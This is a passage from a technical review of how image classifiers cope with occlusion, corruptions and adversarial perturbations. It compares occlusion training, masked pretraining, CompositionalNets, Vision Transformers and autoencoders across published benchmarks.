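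OASIC uses this pool of models, but it also changes the test picture:

1. An existing anomaly detector compares each part of the picture with unoccluded reference photographs and scores how unusual it looks.
2. The program paints the parts with high scores grey.
3. The average score serves as an estimate of how much of the picture is covered.
4. The program picks the model whose p is closest to that estimate.

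The area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion was 23.7 points higher for the full system than for a model trained on clean pictures, and 18.5 points higher than for one trained on pictures with vegetation. Training on vegetation alone therefore added only 5.2 points.

The 18.5 points cannot all be credited to masking the occluder at test time, because the full system was also trained with grey regions instead of vegetation and chooses a model for each picture. Gijzen and colleagues plot results for masking without model selection and for selection without masking. They conclude that both help but report no areas for either. They also did not test a single grey-trained model without masking, which would have isolated the effect of the grey training.

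Masking avoids the problem of transfer by turning an unfamiliar occluder into the grey region used in training. It works only if the program can find the occluder, which becomes harder as less of the car is visible. One measure of the detector is the probability that it scores a covered pixel higher than a visible one, where 50% is chance. With a fifth of the picture covered, this probability was 94 to 96% for all three occluders. With four fifths covered, it fell to 76% for smoke, 67% for vegetation and 58% for rubble.

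### From one occluder to another

In *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2017) compared occluder types using AlexNet and 100 ImageNet classes. They covered the objects with grey rectangles, rendered 3D models, or artificial pictures of objects from the 100 classes. Networks trained on one type always did best on that type, but training on artificial objects also helped against rendered ones, and training on rendered objects helped against grey rectangles. A network trained on all three types had the highest accuracy overall.

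Robustness was just as specific to the severity used in training. A network trained with grey rectangles of one size did best on rectangles of that size and worse than the other networks on other sizes. OASIC's models were less specialized, which fits their training on a range of severities up to p instead of a single one.

The network trained on all types classified 43.4% of pictures correctly when artificial objects covered 30% of the target, against 15.6% for a network trained on unoccluded pictures. However, accuracy on unoccluded pictures fell sharply, from 83.2 to 70.1%. The comparison on occluded pictures also exaggerates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues generated the artificial objects by finding pictures that most strongly activated a class in the network trained on unoccluded pictures. This made the objects unusually misleading for that network.

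They retrained only the top two layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The convolutional features must therefore already have contained evidence about partly hidden objects that the original top layers did not use well. Much of the benefit of occlusion training may come from the classifier rather than the encoder.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better class separation, measured as the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. But at 30% occlusion, the ordinary network had a slightly higher ratio (0.79 against 0.75) despite far lower accuracy. The ratio treats variation in all 100 outputs alike, while accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

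### From one corruption to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known negative result in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained networks similar to ResNet-50 from scratch on 16 broad categories, such as dog and car. A network trained on one distortion classified pictures with that distortion better than people did. But a network trained on either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, scored close to the chance level of 6% on the other, though the two look much alike to people.

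Training on more distortions did little to help networks handle one they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on every distortion in the experiment except one of these two kinds of noise. Each network did well on the eight distortions it was trained on but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on noise can also improve accuracy on other corruptions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on clean ImageNet images, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. Accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1% on the blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C and barely changed on clean images (from 76.1 to 75.9%).

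The strength of the noise was crucial. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 for pixels ranging from 0 to 1, far above the weak noise for which training acts as a penalty on slopes. Drawing the strength at random from a set of lower values gave only 45.2% on the same corruptions. Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the much stronger noise used by Geirhos and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, and the networks they trained on a single distortion received no clean pictures.

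The two results are less contradictory than they seem. A gain of 4.8 points averaged over a dozen corruptions is useful, but small compared with the difference between a network trained on a particular noise and one that was not.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose an explanation for when robustness transfers from training augmentations to test corruptions. They represent each image alteration by the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. They then measure the distance from the test corruption's average shift to the nearest shift produced by any of 100,000 random augmentations.

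To test this measure, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on augmentations more similar to the corruption usually made fewer errors. Some similarities are easy to overlook. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks something like motion blur, and training with such copies reduced errors on motion-blurred pictures. Leaving the test corruption out of training therefore does not guarantee an independent test.

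When the training pictures contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of them contained it. For this reason, Mintun and colleagues use the nearest augmentation instead of the average one, and expect a broad set of augmentations to protect against more unknown corruptions.

They also built a new benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. Every augmentation method they tested had higher error on it than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Adding noise in square patches lowered error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new benchmark. AugMix, which mixes several chains of simple alterations, kept more of its advantage, lowering error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new benchmark. Models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation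 did not consistently do worse on the new benchmark.

One of the new corruptions, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, resembles occlusion. AutoAugment lowered the error on it from 49.4 to 43.8%, perhaps because its shifts and rotations leave empty areas in the training pictures. A network that Rusak and colleagues trained against the most harmful pixel noise they could generate had an error of 56.9%, higher than the ordinary network's. Its training settings also differed in other ways, so the noise may not be the only cause, but the result does not suggest that noise training protects against hidden regions.

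More recent results are similar. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), repainting each training picture in a single artistic style hardly changed a convolutional network's robustness to corruption, but giving up to 16 regions of a picture different styles made the network considerably more robust. But *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on JPEG compression lowered robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

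### Why MAE looks robust in some tests and fragile in others

Masked pretraining is itself a training perturbation, and corruption tests of MAE apply damage that its masks do not resemble. Their results conflict, but the tests also differ in several other ways:

| Study | Pretraining pictures | Use of the encoder | Damage at test time | Result for MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Zhang | clean | codes compared directly | missing patches | more stable than a contrastive and a supervised encoder |
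| He and colleagues | clean | fine-tuned | ImageNet-C | better than training from scratch for the largest encoder, worse for ViT-Base |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | clean | fine-tuned | blur, missing patches, ImageNet-C | high accuracy on many corruptions, no rival tested |
| Van Assel and colleagues | corrupted | linear probe | pixelation, noise, zoom blur | loses over twice as much accuracy as DINO |

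Whether the encoder is fine-tuned or frozen probably explains part of the conflict. Fine-tuning on labelled images can remove nuisance variation that pretraining left in the code, for the same reason that labels make up for poor alignment in the linear model, but a probe has to use the code as it is. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) also used linear probes on frozen encoders, to label the parts of street scenes, and found that MAE's performance dropped faster than that of other encoders as image quality fell.

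Nearest-neighbour tests are even harder for MAE, because they use distances in the code without learning which directions matter, and the same paper found that MAE did badly in them. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) used such tests to compare MAE with contrastive encoders. MAE was more vulnerable to gamma distortion, which changes brightness unevenly. It was slightly more robust to patch shuffling on CIFAR images but less robust on STL-10.

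Fine-tuning does not always make MAE robust, however, since He and colleagues had fine-tuned the MAE encoder that did worse on ImageNet-C than a ViT-Base trained from scratch. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) fine-tuned all its models on clean ImageNet and compared their robustness to corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of style. Models pretrained to sharpen pictures, denoise them or restore their missing frequencies were generally more robust than MAE and SimMIM, a similar masking method. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on corruptions similar to the test ones helps, since nearly half of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are blur or noise.

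When the pretraining pictures are corrupted, MAE has to predict hidden patches from damaged visible ones, and the targets are damaged too. *Token Boosting for Robust Self-Supervised Visual Transformer Pre-training* (2023) shows blurred reconstructions from such training and attributes them to corruption in the visible patches. An encoder pretrained on clean pictures does not have this problem, so the losses measured by Van Assel and colleagues do not contradict the high accuracy that Shrivastava and colleagues report under blur.

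The type of damage matters as well. MAE's codes are most stable when patches are missing, as they are in its training, whereas noise, blur and changes in brightness alter every patch. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* found that fine-grained noise affected an ordinary supervised Vision Transformer less than it affected either masked or contrastive encoders. The paper was testing the common explanation that masked methods rely more on fine detail and contrastive methods more on coarse structure, so that such noise should harm MAE more. This explanation is incomplete at best, since it doesn't account for the supervised encoder's result.

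Some of MAE's weakness under a probe comes from how its codes are spread out rather than from the masks. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues used to push codes apart improved probe accuracy under corruption without changing the masks. They suggest that when classes are further apart, a corrupted picture is less likely to be encoded among pictures of another class. The same penalty raised SimMIM's probe accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures from 54.3 to 61.1%, so part of the gain under corruption may reflect better features overall.

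## Comparisons of trained models on occluded images

One way to choose a network for recognising partly hidden objects is to compare the accuracy of several trained networks on the same occluded images. This ranks the networks but rarely explains the ranking, because they differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in how much occlusion their training included. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest such comparisons in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, using real occluders, 14 model set-ups and 20 human observers.

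### Fourteen set-ups and real occluders

Kassaw and colleagues cropped about 88,000 pictures of objects from the frames of a video collection in which each object is labelled as fully visible, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. The pictures cover 23 classes, such as cats, parrots and zebras. No object appears in both the training and the test pictures.

All the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, and Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned them only on unoccluded pictures. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B are Vision Transformers. CompositionalNet is a convolutional network with a built-in model of occluders. Some set-ups add CutMix or Mixup, which blends two whole pictures. The table gives accuracy on the full test set for eight of the 14 set-ups.

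| Model | Fully visible (%) | Up to half hidden (%) | More than half hidden (%) | Clean accuracy retained at the last level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4 | 76.0 | 59.7 | 67 |
| Swin-B | 89.1 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 67 |
| DeiT-B | 86.2 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 67 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 61 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 65.9 | 47.7 | 60 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 46.8 | 59 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 43.0 | 57 |
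| CompositionalNet | 66.7 | 50.8 | 32.1 | 48 |

These eight rank in the same order at every level. All 14 set-ups lost between 29 and 35 percentage points from the first level to the last, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none has an advantage specific to occlusion. That is true of points lost, but the share of clean accuracy retained ranges from 48 to 67% and is highest for the best models. Hidden parts may not explain all of the loss, because the occluded pictures also show different objects, often in crowded scenes where the occluder is itself a cat or a parrot.

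The study varies CutMix while keeping the architecture fixed. When real occluders hid more than half of the object, CutMix slightly lowered accuracy for ResNeXt (from 49.6 to 48.0%), DeiT (57.4 to 56.7%) and Swin (59.4 to 58.1%). When artificially pasted objects hid as much, CutMix raised accuracy by 3.5, 0.9 and 2.8 points respectively. Pasted objects look more like CutMix's training images than real occluders do. However, the differences are small, and the test set contains only about a thousand separate objects, each shown in many frames. DeiT and Swin are also commonly trained on ImageNet with CutMix, so the versions "without" it may lack it only in fine-tuning.

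### Are artificial occluders a fair substitute?

Artificial occluders are much easier to produce, so Kassaw and colleagues checked whether they rank models the same way. They covered the unoccluded pictures with boxes of white, black, random noise or zebra print, or with objects cut from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The pasted foliage and rubble that Gijzen and colleagues used are also artificial occluders. The next table gives accuracy when more than half of the object is hidden.

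| Model | Real (%) | White (%) | Black (%) | Noise (%) | Zebra print (%) | Pasted object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 59.4 | 72.2 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.8 |
| DeiT-B | 57.4 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 35.9 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B | 47.7 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 36.6 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 32.1 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 24.9 | 43.7 |

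Zebra-print occluders halved DeiT's accuracy compared with a black box but hardly affected Swin's. A statistical test nevertheless rejected the hypothesis that the six kinds of occluder rank the 14 set-ups at random, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models. The test supports this less than it seems to, because five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders, and agreement among those five could produce the result even if the real ranking differed. With up to half of the object hidden, ViT-B ranked eighth on real occluders but last on every artificial kind.

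Artificial occluders are even less reliable for estimating how much accuracy a model will lose. With up to half of the object hidden, white boxes lowered Swin's accuracy by 0.8 points and real occluders lowered it by 14. The more crowded scenes may explain part of the gap.

### People as a yardstick

Even a perfect recogniser would make mistakes when an object's distinguishing parts are hidden, so Kassaw and colleagues used people to estimate the achievable accuracy. They selected 552 sharp, reasonably large pictures, and each of the 20 observers labelled 200 of them by answering increasingly specific questions, starting with ones such as whether the picture shows an animal. They excluded from the analysis two observers who did much worse than others on the same pictures.

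People scored 94.7% on fully visible objects, 86.2% on objects up to half hidden and 80.0% on objects more than half hidden. Swin with Mixup scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. Each level has only 184 pictures, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the human lead of 2.5 to 3 points under occlusion is uncertain. Merging similar classes, such as bird and parrot, hardly changed this lead.

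ViT-B's accuracy was only 67.4% on fully visible objects and fell to 61.4% at the heaviest level of occlusion. It retained 91% of its clean accuracy, more than people did (84%), but still scored far below them at that level.

Fences and foliage, which leave many small gaps, may be harder for networks than solid occluders. In one experiment, grids and slanted lines put Swin further behind people than solid grey boxes did, by about 9% at the heaviest level of occlusion. In another, Kassaw and colleagues covered pictures with regular patterns of small squares. Squares of 4 pixels or less impaired Swin more than people, while squares of 16 pixels affected both about equally.

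They suggest that the cause is the size of Swin's patches, typically 4 by 4 pixels. Large squares that line up with the patches can hide half of them completely and leave the rest untouched, whereas a one-pixel chequerboard hides half of every patch. The explanation is plausible, but the human figures are rough. Five people gave 250 answers on the boxes, grids and lines, spread over 12 combinations of occluder and severity. With about 20 answers per combination, the standard error is around 10 points.

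King and colleagues found that the colour of an occluder can affect people and networks differently. They drew lines across pictures of 80 objects, either in black or in a colour taken from the object or its surroundings. The 165 participants saw an occluded picture for 150 milliseconds, then an unoccluded one, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without lines, 87.4% with black lines, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours, so the choice of colour changed their accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Classical convolutional networks showed the opposite trend, doing worst with black lines, while most transformers followed the same trend as people. The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels and the participants between two answers, so only the order of the colours is comparable.

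### A classifier that expects occluders

A network can also handle occlusion through its design, without any occluded training pictures. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced the classifier of VGG-16 with a model of where the parts of an object usually appear. It works as follows:

1. The convolutional layers compute a vector of features for each position p on a coarse grid over the picture.
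2. The program compares each vector with a dictionary of typical vectors, which often correspond to recognisable parts, such as a wheel.
3. For each class and each of four typical viewpoints, the model stores how likely each dictionary entry is at each position. From this it computes Eₚ, the likelihood of the features at p if the object is visible there.
4. Five occluder models, learned from pictures without any of the target objects, provide Oₚ, the likelihood of the same features if something covers the object. Oₚ is the same for every class.
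5. Each position contributes the better of the two explanations, and the class with the highest total wins. Apart from a fixed prior for occlusion, the total is

s = Σₚ max(log Eₚ, log Oₚ).

Suppose a wheel, a window and a piece of hedge have log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −10 under the car model, and −2, −4 and −5 under the van model. Without an occluder model, the van scores higher, at −11 to the car's −12, only because the hedge looks more like part of a van. If log Oₚ is −3 everywhere and each part takes the higher of its object and occluder scores, the totals become −5 for the car and −8 for the van. The features under the hedge can change as much as before, but they have limited influence on the answer. The design therefore aims to retain accuracy without requiring stable representations.

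Kortylewski and colleagues compared it with training on occluded pictures, using vehicles from MS-COCO with real occluders. They trained both networks on whole pictures, on pictures altered with Cutout, and on pictures with artificial occluders pasted over the vehicles.

| Network and training pictures | 0% hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, whole | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
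| VGG-16, Cutout | 99.3 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16, pasted occluders | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| CompositionalNet, whole | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet, Cutout | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet, pasted occluders | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

At the heaviest level of occlusion, training VGG-16 with pasted occluders closed about three quarters of its gap to the CompositionalNet trained on unoccluded pictures. The remaining 5.5 points amount to four pictures, because that level has only 73 test pictures. The CompositionalNet trained with pasted occluders scored highest at every level. Kassaw and colleagues cite this paper among work suggesting that training on occluded pictures does not help, which is why they fine-tuned only on unoccluded ones. The table contradicts that reading, at least for VGG-16, which gained 18 points at the heaviest level.

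In the larger comparison by Kassaw and colleagues, CompositionalNet came last, below the plain VGG-16 it is built on. They attribute this to the greater variety of scenes and classes. A model that stores the likely position of each part probably suits cars better than cats, which curl up. CompositionalNet was also 9 points behind VGG-16 on fully visible objects, so its handling of occluders cannot be the only problem.

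Kotwal, Deshmukh and Gopal (2024), in *Latent Enhancing Autoencoder for Occluded Image Classification*, insert a small autoencoder between a frozen encoder and its frozen classifier and train it to turn the features of an occluded image into those of the clean one. Additional losses keep the classes apart and encourage correct classification. They trained the autoencoder on artificially occluded vehicles and tested it on real occluders from MS-COCO. With VGG-16, average accuracy over the four occlusion levels rose from 78.8 to 92.1%, compared with 89.9% for a CompositionalNet trained on unoccluded images. With ResNet-50, it rose from 80.6 to 89.9%, compared with 90.9% for CompositionalNet. Because the encoder and classifier stayed frozen, the gains must come from the altered features.

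### OccludedPASCAL3D+

Many later tests use OccludedPASCAL3D+, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*. It consists of PASCAL3D+ photographs of unoccluded objects from 12 classes, with people, animals and plants cut from MS-COCO pasted onto both the object and its surroundings. The object is 20–40, 40–60 or 60–80% hidden and the background 0–20, 20–40 or 40–60%, which gives nine combinations of roughly 10,000 pictures each. Angtian Wang warns in the dataset's documentation, *OccludedPASCAL3D+*, that its occluded training pictures are only for ablations, because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to unseen occlusion. Kotwal and colleagues use the same name for an older set of vehicle pictures whose occluders also include white, noise and texture boxes, so scores under this name are not always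 comparable.

Varying how much of the background is hidden, separately from the object, lets researchers measure how much a network relies on context. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that locates and classifies objects. With 60–80% of the object hidden, its score fell from 46.3 at the lowest level of background occlusion to 27.0 at the highest. Training with Cutout raised the score at the highest level to 37.5. A CompositionalNet that models object and context separately reached 68.2, although it scored lower than Faster R-CNN on unoccluded images (92.6 against 98.0).

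### Dropping patches from Vision Transformers

Vision Transformers' reputation for handling occlusion owes much to an earlier, easier test. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures. With half of the 196 patches gone, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, scored 70%. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the patches gone. In a separate test, Naseer and colleagues removed the most important patches first, much as Shrivastava and colleagues later did with MAE.

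With half of the image patches removed, the correlation between the features of clean and occluded images was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

Large black areas evidently disrupt ResNet-50 even when they hide no part of the object. Naseer and colleagues also shrank whole pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and placed each in a corner of a black 224-by-224 square. ResNet-50 scored 5.4% on these images, while DeiT-S scored 62.9%. Missing visual information therefore cannot explain all of ResNet-50's failure on occluded images.

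Training may account for some of the difference, since DeiT is trained with much heavier augmentation than an ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture probably matters too, because ViT-L, a larger transformer without DeiT's augmentation, had a correlation of 0.81. *MixPro* (2023) kept the DeiT-S architecture and changed only the augmentation, mixing pairs of images using a mask made of patches. Accuracy improved at every level of patch dropping, so architecture alone does not determine the result.

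The test also suits transformers because the black squares match their patch grid, so every patch is either intact or completely black. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks off the grid, transformers generally kept their lead over convolutional networks, but ViT-L's accuracy dropped significantly. Removing single pixels instead of patches lowered accuracy further for the same hidden area. When the masks were blocks of 56 by 56 pixels, the transformers' lead shrank considerably.

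The difference narrows much more when real objects cover part of the target. In the tests by Kassaw and colleagues, DeiT-B led ResNet-50 by 11 points when real occluders hid more than half of the object, but it already led by 7 points on fully visible objects. DeiT-S led by 70 points when half of the patches were blacked out. The two tests use different classes and training, but performance with missing patches is clearly a poor guide to performance with real occluders.

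### Newer encoders and vision-language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that scattered occluders are difficult for trained models. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Snow and rain, which hide many small parts of a vehicle, lowered accuracy far more than solid occluders did, and transformer versions withstood them better than convolutional ones. Fine-tuning on military vehicles raised accuracy on unoccluded images but reduced robustness, especially when only the classifier was adjusted.

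*Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) tested an older CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, on one image from each of 300 video sequences. Classification failed once the fragments covered more than 30% of the image. After a program reconstructed the hidden parts from the video, classification was perfect with up to 90% of the image covered. The reconstruction uses other frames, so this result does not show that a single image with 90% covered contains enough evidence for classification.

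*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that answer questions about pictures can tell if an object is partly hidden, how much of it is hidden and what the complete object looks like. None of the 22 models matched the baseline set by three human volunteers, and many were close to chance at telling whether an object was occluded. Larger models and longer reasoning helped only to a limited extent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is no longer current. These scores do not measure classification, because a model can correctly name a half-hidden van without being able to estimate how much of it is missing.

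Some newer comparisons use pose instead of class labels. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) estimated the orientation of objects in OccludedPASCAL3D+. Accuracy fell from 79.8% on whole objects to 63.0% when pasted objects hid 60–80% of the target. A single black rectangle over 70% of the object's bounding box lowered it to 44.0%. Solid occluders are therefore not always easier than pasted objects, though the two results are not directly comparable because the first measures occlusion as a share of the object and the second as a share of its bounding box.

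*PoseBench* (2026) used encoders to find pictures of objects in the same pose. As the visible share of the surface fell below a quarter, DINOv2's scores fell the least, while those of BEiT and a supervised Vision Transformer fell the most. DeiT III's scores hardly changed, but only because they were low at every level. BEiT is pretrained by predicting masked patches, and DINOv2, like DINOv3, by combining masked prediction with matching crops, so both the most robust encoder and one of the least robust were trained with masking. DINOv2 also trained on far more pictures, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of masking from that of the crops or the extra data.

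## Perturbations chosen by an attacker

A network that recognises cars behind almost any hedge may still misclassify a fully visible car after a change too small for a person to see. Hedges, fog and camera noise don't depend on the network, but an attacker who has its weights can calculate which small change does the most harm. Training on random occlusion and corruption gives little protection against these adversarial perturbations, and a linear model shows why.

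### Random and worst directions

Consider a classifier that computes the score w · x from the d numbers in a picture and answers "car" if the score is positive. A perturbation δ of length ε changes the score by

w · δ = ε‖w‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and δ. The squared cosines of the angles between w and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so for a random direction the average squared cosine is 1/d. Random noise therefore typically shifts the score by about ε‖w‖/√d, while a perturbation in the worst direction shifts it by ε‖w‖. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the worst shift is about 55 times the typical one. At 224 by 224 pixels it is 388 times.

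Suppose a small picture has a score of 3, and random noise typically moves that score by 0.1. The noise would have to move the score by 30 times its typical amount to change the answer, which practically never happens. A perturbation of the same length chosen by an attacker lowers the score by 5.5, which is enough to change the answer.

Training on more random noise does not close this gap. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the worst one exceeds 0.1 only about once in 70 million draws. Training on weak noise penalizes slopes, which makes w smaller, but this reduces both shifts in the same proportion.

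Most tests limit how much each input number can change instead of limiting the total length of the perturbation. The worst perturbation then raises or lowers every number by the full allowance ε, depending on the sign of its weight, and shifts the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Random masking favours the weights (1, 1) over (2, 0) because relying on several clues helps when one disappears. But the worst shift is 2ε for both sets, so relying on several clues doesn't help when an attacker changes all of them slightly.

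Deep networks are not linear, but for small changes the gradient of the score takes the place of w. A one-step attack changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, in the direction given by the gradient. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, which usually makes it more effective. These perturbations are small compared with occlusions. In the earlier example, hiding a quarter of a photograph behind a hedge moved the photograph a distance of 58, while changing every number by 4/255, a common limit, moves it only 6.

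### The gap in trained encoders

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary and attacker-chosen perturbations on the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. A classifier trained on the encoder's representations scored 96.3% on clean photographs, 94.5% after blurring and 95.8% after JPEG compression. An attack that changed pixel values by about 1% of their full range reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

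A second attack did not use the classifier. It searched for the perturbation that most reduced the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed codes, after subtracting the average code so that a component common to all pictures could not hide the shift. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% when applied to the patch codes. The encoder's representation is therefore unstable too, not only the classifier.

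Masked pretraining does not prevent this. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the attack on the codes reduced accuracy to 6.2% for a frozen MAE encoder and to 9.9% for MSN, which trains an encoder to match the code of a partly masked picture to that of another view. By contrast, Shrivastava and colleagues found that random masks hardly change the direction of MAE's codes.

After full fine-tuning, MAE's accuracy under the same attack was 87.3%. However, Pulfer and colleagues had computed the perturbations on the encoder as it was before fine-tuning changed its weights. Attacking the fine-tuned network directly is far more effective. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and ten steps reduced a fine-tuned MAE's ImageNet accuracy from 83.05% to 0.25%.

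### The same augmentations under occlusion and attack

In *AGVBench*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared 30 augmentation methods on infrared images of palm and finger veins, which can identify people. For the occlusion test, they covered up to half of each image with black squares and used ResNet-18 networks trained with ten of the methods. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with Cutout, CutMix and PuzzleMix, which combines the most informative regions of two pictures, but fell quickly with the other seven.

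The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on two palm-vein datasets, with and without an attack. The ten-step attack is the stronger of the two.

| Augmentation | TJU600: clean (%) | One step (%) | Ten steps (%) | SCUT1100: clean (%) | One step (%) | Ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.55 | 40.93 | 30.45 | 96.05 | 90.38 | 89.86 |
| Cutout | 87.38 | 32.80 | 16.05 | 86.89 | 65.44 | 62.66 |
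| Random Erasing | 87.37 | 50.07 | 40.82 | 96.00 | 90.84 | 90.36 |
| CutMix | 92.97 | 51.53 | 28.13 | 98.76 | 95.53 | 94.55 |
| PuzzleMix | 95.25 | 30.75 | 6.70 | 99.13 | 93.49 | 89.55 |
| Mixup | 93.90 | 18.80 | 4.87 | 99.09 | 91.73 | 85.58 |
| Label smoothing | 94.88 | 75.18 | 70.37 | 98.35 | 96.34 | 96.18 |

PuzzleMix shows most clearly that a method can be robust to occlusion but not to attack. On TJU600 it was among the most stable methods under occlusion and had the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its accuracy under the ten-step attack was less than a quarter of that achieved without augmentation. Cutout was also stable under occlusion, yet it nearly halved accuracy under the same attack. CutMix improved accuracy under the one-step attack and slightly reduced it under the ten-step attack, while Random Erasing improved it under both. Hiding parts of the training images therefore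 has no consistent effect on adversarial robustness.

The ranking also depends on the dataset and the architecture. On SCUT1100, Mixup did slightly better than no augmentation against the one-step attack but worse against the ten-step attack. With a small Vision Transformer on TJU600, Mixup raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 2.75% to 15.47%.

Li and colleagues attribute Mixup's weakness to its mixed labels, which they say blur the boundaries between classes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because label smoothing also replaces hard labels with soft ones and had the best scores under attack. Those scores may overstate its robustness, though. Both attacks use gradients to find harmful perturbations, and label smoothing can make the gradients less useful for this without removing the perturbations.

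The attacks were also very weak. They could change each pixel by at most 0.2/255, a fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture would round the perturbation away. Even 70% accuracy under such an attack is little evidence of resistance at 4/255, a limit 20 times as large.

### Autoencoders trained for stable codes

In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) train the encoder itself to resist chosen perturbations, without generating any attacks during training. They start from a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each picture a range of possible codes, described by a mean and a spread. They found that when an ordinary VAE decodes a code into a picture and encodes that picture again, the new code can differ considerably from the original.

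Their version, the AVAE, adds this loop to training. It draws a code z for a training picture, decodes it and encodes the result as z′. Apart from a constant, the added penalty is

‖z′ − az‖² / (2(1 − a²)),

where a sets how closely the two codes must agree. At a = 0.975, the value they used for their main results, the penalty is about ten times the squared distance. A further term rewards spread in the second code, and the usual reconstruction loss keeps the codes informative. Deperrois and colleagues' occlusion phase uses nearly the same loop, but covers parts of the generated picture before encoding it.

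To test the codes, Cemgil and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean pictures, then attacked encoder and probe together. One baseline was a smooth encoder, an earlier method that generates attacks during training. The table gives accuracy on coloured handwritten digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Clean (%) | Limit 0.1 (%) | Limit 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
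| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The smooth encoder trained at 0.1 failed almost completely at 0.2, much as networks trained on one severity of occlusion do badly at others. The AVAE's accuracy fell more gradually. It took 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary VAE, while the smooth encoder took four times as long. However, the AVAE's generated pictures were somewhat worse.

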